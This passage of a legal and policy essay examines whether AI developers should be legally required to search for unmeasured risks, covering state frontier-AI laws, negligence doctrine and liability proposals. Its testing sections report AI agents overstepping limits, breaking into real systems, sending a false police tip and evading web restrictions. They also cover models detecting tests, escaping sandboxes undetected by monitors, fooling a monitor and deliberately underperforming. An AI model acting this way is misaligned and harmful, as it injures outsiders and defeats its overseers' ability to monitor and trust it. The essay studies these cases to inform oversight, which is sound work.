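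The assessments sent to the state cover risk from a model's use inside the company, such as in AI research. The official summary refers to "any assessment", so this clause alone would not require a developer to carry one out. The framework requirement partly makes up for this, because a large developer must describe how it assesses that risk and then do what it described.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning behind this approach. Lawmakers may write bad rules into law if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and allows government bodies to check their claims. The evidence can then inform later laws. But if companies choose the tests, the state will learn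 most about the risks they already chose to measure.

### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could hardly have known whether it met that standard without investigating. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It replaced the original text with language close to that of California's law and dropped the prohibition.

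New York's new specialist regulator, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, will receive the developers' safety reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office can also write rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It might use that power to require more detail about testing, though a developer could challenge any rule that went beyond the Act.

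Like California, New York requires developers to publish a report when they release a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It is unclear whether that phrase would cover an update like OpenAI's in April 2025, which changed the model more than the company had expected.

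Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it closely mirrors California's and New York's. The main difference is that a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, starting in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two laws.

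An auditor could discover that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run. But according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audits measure companies against "their own standards". An auditor therefore need not ask whether a developer promised enough, and a developer that promised very little could pass every year.

### A duty to investigate, or a duty to keep promises?

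A large developer could publish a framework that says it will check for biological weapons risk with a single multiple-choice quiz, then give the quiz to each new model and report the scores. This would arguably satisfy all three state laws. An attorney general could object that such a thin document does not describe how the company assesses the risk, but the laws set no minimum number or quality of tests. The same developer would not meet the requirements in Europe, where its evaluations must reflect the state of the art.

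The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to securities law, under which a company may sell a poor investment as long as it describes the investment honestly. Disclosure lets investors compare companies and avoid the bad ones, and it could likewise let business customers compare safety frameworks before choosing a model. But it does little for the victims of a cyberattack, who never chose the model involved.

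The state laws still create a limited duty to investigate. A large developer must disclose how it looks for catastrophic capabilities and must run any tests it has promised. But a developer can violate a long, specific framework in more ways than a short, vague one. Publish-and-follow laws may therefore penalize developers for what they promise, much as Wagner argued that tort law penalizes chemical companies for what they learn.

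A state fine alone is a weak deterrent. A developer that skipped a promised $5 million test would face at most $1 million for a single violation in California, so it could save money even if it was certain to be caught. State penalties can add up if there are several violations, and a public lawsuit would embarrass the company. The EU's maximum fine is much larger, and would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover.

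### How a statute can change a negligence case

None of the three state laws lets an injured person sue a developer simply for breaking it. In Illinois, for instance, only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But a statute can affect an ordinary negligence claim under a doctrine called negligence per se. Where the doctrine applies, breaking a safety law counts as carelessness, so the jury does not have to decide what a careful company would have done.

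The doctrine has limits. The law must have been meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect people like the plaintiff. States also give a violation different weight:

- In California, it creates a presumption of carelessness. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done.
- In New York, breaking a statute that sets a specific duty can settle the question of carelessness, while breaking an agency's rule is only some evidence of it. Testing rules written by the new state office would therefore carry less weight in court than the RAISE Act itself.
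- In Illinois, breaking a safety statute is evidence of carelessness that the jury may accept or reject.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model's ability to attack hospitals' computer systems, then skips the test to meet a launch date. The model attacks several hospitals without human oversight and causes $2 billion of property damage. A hospital suing in California could argue that SB 53 was meant to prevent this kind of harm, and that the developer violated the law by ignoring its own framework. The court might then presume carelessness. That would help with the first of the plaintiff's four steps, but the hospital would still have to prove the other three, which concern causation.

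The ChatGPT user could not use SB 53 this way, because California did not write it to prevent injuries like his. The hospital could not use it either if the developer had never promised to run the test. The hospital would then have to persuade a jury that a careful developer would have run the test, so the developer that promised less is again in a better position.

A legislature can block this route completely. California's consumer privacy law, for example, may not serve as the basis for a private claim under any other law. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), by contrast, preserves rights and remedies under existing law. It also includes a finding that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same words. A finding creates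 no duty by itself, but it suggests that both legislatures expected negligence law to continue to apply alongside their statutes.

Developers will cite their legal compliance when sued. Juries can generally consider that compliance, but courts usually treat a safety statute as a minimum, so obeying it does not prove that a company was careful. Compliance with SB 53 should count for little as evidence of adequate testing, since SB 53 names no tests. Developers' published frameworks may matter more. If three competitors say they test for a danger, a plaintiff can use their frameworks to show that the test was practical and that the defendant should have run it.

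In Europe, if courts treat Article 55 of the AI Act as a mandatory safety requirement, a developer that breaches it may face a presumption under the directive on defective products that its model was defective.

### Can the federal government override the state laws?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, state laws that conflict with it. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law preempting the three frontier statutes.

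President Trump has tried to restrain the states without Congress through an executive order of December 11, 2025, which threatened to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), the order led several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, to repeal or narrow legislation, but it did not stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase a state's AI law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). That is broadly right about an executive order alone, but an agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, though only if Congress has given it the power to regulate the subject.

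A bipartisan House proposal from June would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard is possible.

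The wording of any federal law would affect injured people as well as state regulators. If Congress banned state "requirements" for frontier models, as it did for medical devices, without expressly protecting lawsuits, courts might follow *Riegel v. Medtronic* and dismiss claims that a developer should have tested its model more thoroughly. They might do so even if no federal rule required any testing.

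## Can a developer test for a risk nobody has defined?

Europe's Code of Practice requires developers to look beyond a fixed list of risks but does not define how much searching is enough. The main objection to a duty to search for unknown dangers is that the search has no natural end, and a court judges it afterwards, once the danger is known and the missing test seems obvious and cheap. A lawyer could still fault a developer that ran 10,000 tests for omitting one more. Bexis made a similar complaint on behalf of drug companies, and Groban's worry about hindsight helped Gilead win.

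A duty to find every danger would be absurd, but developers can search for dangers without naming them first. The objection is based on the assumption that a search only tests for dangers someone has already named.

### Searching without a named danger

In open-ended red-teaming, testers put a model in a realistic situation, give it tools and conflicting pressures, and look for anything that goes wrong. In case studies from 2026, Anthropic describes AI agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabeling a transcript and coaching a human to act for them. Once testers have seen a specific failure, developers can write an ordinary evaluation to measure how often it happens.

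The weakness is that testers invent the situation. In one Anthropic scenario, Claude kept raising the alarm about a failed safety test after a simulated version of the company's chief executive told it to stop. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) notes that such deliberately constructed scenarios raise questions about what the findings can prove. These tests can show that a behavior is possible, but not how common it is.

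In hazard analysis, a method from engineering, a team goes through a system part by part and asks how each part could fail, whether by doing too much, too little, or the right thing at the wrong time. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the team might have asked what would happen if users gave a thumbs-up to the wrong answers. By asking that, the team could identify flattery as a risk even if nobody had yet seen the model flatter anyone.

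A model's weights have no labeled parts, so this method works best on the tasks, tools and permissions around the model. Anthropic did a comparable review in April 2026, when it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks it uses to train and score its models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it flagged more than 10 percent of these environments for faults such as broken tasks and scores that a model could earn by cheating.

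Developers can also use software to review records of what their models have done. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, staff gathering records for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, noticed a batch of transcripts that the scan had missed. That batch contained a fourth incident, from January.

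Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, to Claude for closer review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Incident reports and outside researchers also proved valuable, since one company's disclosure started the search and preparing for an outside review exposed the gap in it.

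Outside researchers can also find problems through their own tests, sometimes by accident. In August, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, far outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work around October 1, after adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

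In a staged release, a developer exposes a few people to a model before it exposes many. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview before letting its own staff use the model as an agent, according to *Section 4a*, an unofficial digest of the company's report on the model. Checks can also begin during training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that the model it was training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. Probably nobody had planned a test for this behavior, but people were reading what the model wrote.

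### Anthropic's October 2026 review

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a second set of cases, mostly from ordinary tasks such as searching the web and analyzing data. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior: Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact "minimal".

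According to the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), the company found these cases during a review of its models' activity that began in July. Some had happened well before anyone noticed.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the most troubling case, in which Anthropic had instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent a tip claiming to recall "someone matching the description" near the street named there, although the page contained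 no description of the killer.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and, by most accounts, told the police on October 7. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

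By those dates, 81 days passed between the tip and the notice to police, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident, like the one in Europe's Code, could have affected only the last nine days. A law would have to make developers look at what their models had done to shorten the other 72. Until that summer, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests were over.

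Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It moved some public evaluations offline, dropped others, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems. It also adjusted its training and built tools that blocked every case in the report. Anthropic already knew about those cases when it tested the tools, which makes that result weaker than it sounds. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification".

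Running evaluations offline protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use. A developer would need convincing copies of real websites to see what its model does with a police tip form.

### What a clean result is worth

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one alignment test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in such a test in 96 percent of cases. OpenAI has also reported that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). Apollo Research could not properly evaluate the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, partly because of such awareness, according to Ivanov in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

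When a model considers the possibility that it is being tested, the tester usually cannot tell whether it has changed its behavior, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model has some dangerous tendency, and has a test that would expose the tendency nine times in ten. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 2 percent. If a model with the tendency hid it in half of all tests, a clean result would lower the chance only to 12 percent. If it hid the tendency in 96 percent of tests, the chance would fall only to 19 percent.

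A bad result is harder to dismiss than a good one, but it can also mislead. In the most serious of the July incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository and used a login leaked from one of the 15 systems that installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result predicts.

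A weak test can also miss a capability that a determined attacker would find. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, but every system they tested remained vulnerable, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A team that stopped after an hour might have reported that the newer model was secure. Models can also underperform deliberately when told to, although AISI had found no evidence of them doing so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

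Developers have often relied on reading a model's written reasoning to see what it is trying to do, but this is becoming less dependable. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. These estimates come from AISI's December report, as summarized by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

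AISI also told models to escape from simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused to try in 64 percent of runs. It escaped undetected in 45 percent of the attempts it made, or about 16 percent of all runs. Earlier models escaped undetected in less than 15 percent of their attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

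Reading a model's reasoning does not always help either. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's written claim that nothing was real. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

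Other harms are rare. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its outputs, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, part of the same unofficial digest. If the true rate were 0.01 percent, a test of 1,000 outputs would have a 90 percent chance of missing the behavior. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30,000 outputs with no instance of it to rule out a rate that high with 95 percent confidence. At the same rate, a service that produced 100 million outputs a day would produce 10,000 cases daily.

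### Judging the search or the result

Because of these limits, it is unfair to blame every missed danger on a poor search, and a clean test may not mean the search was good. A court or regulator can instead examine whether the search was reasonable, documented and independent.

The July incidents show how judging a developer's process differs from judging the result. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of such serious misbehavior. The company acknowledges that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. Only hindsight shows the need for that particular test, but the need to check that an environment described as offline really was offline was clear beforehand. Anthropic also acknowledges that it had largely relied on that one layer of protection. An inquiry into process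 could therefore fault the company for skipping the check but not for failing to run the test.

If a developer documents which risks it chose not to examine, a court could ask whether that choice was sensible at the time. In a 2025 pilot report, for example, Anthropic argued that its models posed no significant risk of sabotage, and stated that it was leaving out threats in which humans intended the harm. Without such a record, a developer could later claim to have considered every risk.

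Independent evaluation matters because a company investigating itself chooses where to look. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the evaluator transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks and can continue if both sides agree. The terms are generous, but Anthropic offered them voluntarily, after the incidents.

A developer judged by its process may follow every step and still find nothing because its methods are poor. One remedy is to test those methods on a model with a known problem. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed training environments to study the effects, and in simulations the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. A developer could give auditors a model like that without telling them what was wrong with it. If they failed to find the problem, their clean report on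 the real model would deserve little weight.

Two separate teams can also help answer the complaint that a search has no stopping point, because the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many problems remain. Biologists use a similar calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose one team finds 20 problems and another finds 15, with ten on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so it probably finds about half of all problems, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the teams have found 25, leaving perhaps five. That estimate would give a developer a better reason to stop than a launch date. But it is too low if both teams have the same blind spots, as they might if they trained at the same company, and it doesn't measure how serious the remaining problems are.

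However good the search, only a rule based on results, such as Weil's strict liability, would compensate someone hurt by a danger it missed.

### What should start a search

No developer can run its broadest search for risks every day, so a legal duty needs to define the events that trigger it. A credible warning, a jump in capability and a new use seem like workable triggers.

A warning is credible if it is specific and comes from someone in a position to know, or if several people report the same thing independently. It may come from staff, users, outside researchers or another company's incident. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, served as a warning to Anthropic. This trigger resembles comment c's "reasonable grounds to suspect" a danger, but it would also apply before release.

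A developer should define what counts as a jump in capability before training, or it will be tempted to decide afterwards that the jump was small. A good example is the rise from six minutes to 40 in what a model can work out silently. After a jump like that, a company that relied on reading its models' reasoning would have to check whether its monitors still worked, even if nobody had named a particular harm.

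A new use may come from a new tool, a new group of customers or a habit that users develop. Habits are the hardest to notice because they grow slowly. A developer should therefore compare current use with use at the time of its last broad search, rather than with use last month.

The triggers work better for some of the four kinds of risk than for others. They add little for known risks, though a new use can be a reason to measure the danger again. For suspected but unmeasured risks, a credible warning is usually enough to require a test. OpenAI, for example, would have had to test for sycophancy before its April 2025 update because it had discussed the risk internally.

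If nobody has thought of a risk that reasonable testing would reveal, there may be no warning of it. A jump in capability or a new use can still prompt a developer to search broadly. Letting a model act on randomly chosen live webpages was arguably a new use, and in a hazard analysis the developer would have asked what the model could send and to whom. The developer might still have missed the police form, since whoever wrote the instructions had thought of purchases and logins but not of forms. Reviewing the transcripts promptly would have been better protection.

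No trigger for an investigation can reveal a risk that is undiscoverable at the time. But a developer that keeps monitoring can discover the first harm sooner. The first reliable report of that harm then becomes a credible warning for that developer and for every other company with a similar model.

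## How could the duty be written, and what are the objections?

Anyone drafting a duty to investigate has to settle who decides what a developer must test, who checks the work, and what the penalty is for a breach. A jury might decide all of this after somebody is hurt, or an agency might decide it before a model is released. Proposals from 2026 include both approaches.

### A model bill for state legislatures

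In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute released the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a template for state legislation. It would create no regulator and rely entirely on lawsuits.

Section 4 classifies a frontier model as a product, a question American courts have not settled, and extends product liability to harmful outputs, even those nobody foresaw. A developer could not defend itself by saying its model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Section 5 treats the developer as the manufacturer unless the developer proves that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. A developer that publishes a model's weights could not use this exception for changes it should have known the release would enable.

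Section 7 keeps the ordinary rules on defects but adds a list of things a court must consider. One is whether the developer's testing before release was "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence", given what the model can do and how people will foreseeably use it. The relevant tests include:

- evaluations of whether the model could cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm, large-scale property damage or major disruption of critical infrastructure;
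- attempts by suitably independent testers to make the model fail;
- tests in any high-risk field where people will foreseeably use it;
- tests of whether a person could really stop the model in realistic conditions.

Because the list includes severe psychological harm, the bill would cover many of the injuries alleged in the chatbot lawsuits, which mostly fall outside California's SB 53.

The bill would change the rule in *Kociemba* only slightly. Judges already let juries hear about missing tests as evidence of a defect, and the bill would require them to consider that evidence. A plaintiff who could find nothing wrong with the model would probably still lose. But the hypothetical ChatGPT user who stopped his medication could argue that a defective design caused the model's praise. He would have to prove that the praise led him to stop, but he would not have to prove what a sycophancy test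 would have found.

Courts must also consider whether the developer tested again after "material capability enhancement, fine-tuning, or change in deployment configuration". OpenAI's April 2025 update involved further training, so it would almost certainly have counted, even if the company expected its effects to be subtle. The wording may be too broad, since it could also cover the new instructions OpenAI gave the model to limit the damage from that update. A legislature could fix this by letting developers make emergency repairs first and test them immediately afterwards.

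Developers would have to keep records for at least six years after release, including logs of the model's behavior, evaluation results and incident reports. If a developer cannot produce these records, the court may draw an adverse inference. It is unclear whether this applies to a developer that never ran the relevant test. The records must be "sufficient to establish" how the developer tested, so a court could hold that a developer with no test records has violated the requirement. That reading would make it risky not to test. But a court might draw the inference only when a developer lost or withheld records, so a legislature that wants the broader rule should state it explicitly.

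The adverse inference has two other drawbacks. It applies only to the question of defect, so it does not directly help a plaintiff prove causation. It would also probably lead a cautious developer to keep six years of complete chat logs, containing intimate details of millions of people's lives, even if samples would be enough.

The bill takes a position between *Beshada* and *Feldman* on the state-of-the-art defense. Courts would judge the developer by the state of the art at the time, but following it "shall not by itself preclude a finding of defectiveness" if the model fell short on testing, safety protocols or human control. A developer that used the best methods in its field could therefore lose if a court thought it had tested too narrowly or relied too much on its own staff. Obeying a regulation or an industry standard would not be a complete defense either.

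### Extra damages for failing to look

Ordinary compensation may not be enough to make testing worthwhile, because many victims cannot prove their cases. Ramakrishnan suggests four ways in which a legislature could raise the stakes for a developer that has wrongfully injured someone:

1. The developer pays extra damages, to the plaintiff or the government, if it did not discover and disclose the harmful incident. In a milder version, it pays them only if it took no reasonable measures to do so.
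2. It pays extra damages if it did not employ competent and credibly independent outsiders to investigate risks of that kind periodically.
3. After certain catastrophes, its officers and directors are personally liable if it did not employ such outsiders.
4. After certain catastrophes, the company and its directors face penalties or extra damages if it omitted a concrete precaution that a comparable developer used, and the omission plausibly contributed to the harm.

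The size of the extra damages should depend on how often victims win. In the earlier example, where the developer had reason to skip a $5 million test, victims won one time in ten. Damages of slightly more than 1.6 times their losses would make running the test cheaper than skipping it, and damages of ten times their losses would make the developer's expected liability equal to the full expected harm.

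Developers may need a stronger incentive to disclose. Suppose an incident causes $10 million of harm, and the victims have a 20 percent chance of winning if the developer stays silent and 80 percent if it discloses. The developer would then pay $2 million on average if it stayed silent and $8 million if it disclosed. Disclosure would be cheaper only if damages for concealment were more than four times the victims' losses.

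One argument for making directors personally liable is that they decide whether to pay for safety work, and shareholders' losses are limited if the company goes bankrupt. No director could compensate the victims of a catastrophe, but most would hire outside investigators to protect their own savings. This incentive would be weaker if the company could promise to cover directors' losses or buy them insurance, so a statute would need to restrict both.

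The fourth option would help good tests spread, because a developer that ignored a competitor's useful test would be taking a large risk. It would also make the plaintiff's case easier to prove, since the plaintiff would only have to show that the omission was a plausible cause of the harm. But it would not help with a danger that no company tests for.

The two options that depend on outside investigators assume that developers can find independent ones. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the main evaluation organizations and make up most of their staff. Many of them probably still own shares in those companies. The organizations also need developers to give them access to models voluntarily, so they have reason not to offend developers. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence, and banning investigators from holding shares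 in the companies they review would deal with the financial conflict.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes could outweigh companies' incentives to avoid looking for risks, so he favors compulsory investigation, with private firms or government officials checking the work.

### What lawmakers and one developer have proposed

In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

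A company might satisfy a duty of care by guarding only against the dangers it already knows about, so such a duty would not necessarily require it to investigate others. But Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators were also considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps. A developer would struggle to prove that its precautions worked against a danger it had never measured.

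*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the senators had not published a text and that their main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons.

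The talks had stalled by the end of September. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair, said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Congress had still passed no such law in early December. If it passes none before the new Congress meets in January, the negotiators will have to start again with Democrats in control of both chambers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes two other Democratic plans: a House member's draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, and a framework from Cantwell on catastrophic risks.

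Britain has no statute on frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute tests models with developers' voluntary cooperation but is not a regulator. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on November 18 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

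The committee identifies ten gaps in British law, including no requirement for safety evidence before release, independent verification or incident reports, no power to halt a model, and inadequate liability and redress. It thinks Britain may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside rules for specific risks and protections for digital rights. A duty to prevent harm could have the same weakness as a lawsuit if nobody enforced it until harm occurred. Requiring safety evidence before release would address this, because a missing test would then count against the developer, as it does in drug law.

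The government normally has two months to answer a committee's report, so its answer to this one would be due in mid-January 2027. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already called in September for new legislation and a single AI regulator. Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026) reports that the committee's recommendations include due diligence duties for developers and for the organizations that use their models.

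Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed the most intrusive checks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: compulsory risk assessments; testing and auditing; evaluators embedded inside companies; a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement; and government control over the pace of frontier development. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

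Embedded evaluators matter most for unmeasured risks. An auditor who receives a finished report sees the tests a company ran, but an evaluator with an employee's access can also hear what worries the staff and ask why nobody has tested for it. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Amodei calls his plan an early outline, and in early December it had been public for less than a week. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei's essay also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed some training.

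| Design | Who decides what to test | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute bill | The developer, then a court after an injury | The plaintiff's experts | Compensation |
| Ramakrishnan's extra damages | The developer, then a court after an injury | Outside investigators, if the developer hires them | Extra damages, and perhaps the directors' own money |
| Ramakrishnan's required investigation | The developer, under outside supervision | Private firms or officials | For the legislature to set |
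| Senate draft | Still in dispute | Still in dispute, though the commerce secretary might demand proof | Possibly a blocked release |
| UK committee's approach | Government defines the acceptable risks | Independent verifiers | Possibly a halted release |
| Amodei's plan | The developer, subject to legal requirements | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Possibly a block on risky training |

The power to block a release gives developers a reason to test even for harms that no victim could prove in court. It also requires a great deal of trust in whoever holds it.

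### Making it safer to look

A legislature can also reduce the legal penalty for knowing about a risk by protecting developers that investigate. Every such protection disadvantages injured people or the public, so it needs to lead to testing that would not otherwise happen.

A safe harbor protects a company from some liability if it meets set conditions. Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, proposed one that year in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Private bodies authorized and overseen by the government would certify developers that chose to take part, and certification would protect those developers from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. A person injured through misuse could go uncompensated even if the certifier had never considered the danger. Patients harmed by approved medical devices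 are in a similar position after *Riegel v. Medtronic*.

A narrower safe harbor would take less away from victims. The EPA, for example, can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. The agency can still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the rules, and injured people can still sue. An AI statute could likewise shield developers from punitive damages if they test for a danger, report the result and act on it. Victims would still recover their losses, but the threat of punitive damages would no longer deter those developers.

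A limited privilege would keep some records of testing out of court. Under a 2005 federal law, American hospitals can send analyses of their own mistakes to patient safety organizations, and patients' lawyers generally cannot obtain them. The privilege does not cover medical records, so a patient can still find out what happened. A comparable rule for AI might protect staff's frank discussion of an evaluation, but not the results or the logs of the model's responses to users.

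If the privilege covered the results too, someone in Cinderella Jones's position might face a developer that had done the crucial study and could lawfully hide it. The dispute over Meta's research shows that a company's lawyers might be eager to use such a rule. A legislature could limit the damage by giving regulators full access and ending the privilege if the developer failed to fix or disclose the danger within, say, 90 days.

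Confidential reporting could be modeled on aviation. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules, generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes are not protected. An AI version could collect reports of near misses, such as an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment. The public would not learn which company's model was involved, but no injured person would lose a claim, so this seems to have the smallest drawback of the protections.

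### Cost and delay

Testing has fixed costs that burden small companies most. A $20 million testing program would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company earning $20 billion a year, but 20 percent at one earning $100 million. The usual reply is to exempt small developers, as California, New York and Illinois do for their main duties. The Future of Life Institute's bill has no such exemption, although a court could consider a developer's size when deciding what testing was reasonable.

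A drawback of exempting companies with low revenue is that a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. It might be better to require every developer of a sufficiently capable model to run a short set of tests for the gravest dangers. A public body would supply these tests for free, and only large companies would have to search more broadly for risks.

Critics also warn that a duty to investigate would delay useful models. Such a delay matters, particularly if the new model gives better medical advice or finds security flaws that its predecessor missed. But people can usually keep using the previous model in the meantime, so they lose only the improvement. Many tests also take only weeks, whereas a drug trial can take years.

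If an agency must approve a release, its review could take much longer than the tests. A deadline would help, but the legislature would have to decide what happens when the agency misses it. American drug law let companies sell a new drug if the FDA did not object in time, until Congress changed the rule after thalidomide. A missed deadline should probably block a release that involves one of the few capabilities that could cause mass deaths. In other cases, the developer could begin a limited release.

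### Box-ticking and expertise

A company can meet a testing requirement by repeating familiar tests, without learning anything. A partial remedy is to check the quality of the search, for instance by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether the developer's auditors can find it. Liability also helps if compliance is not a complete defense, because a developer that ran only the required tests could still lose in court. A developer that could earn immunity with a certificate would have little reason to look beyond the certifier's list, which is a reason to be wary of broad safe harbors.

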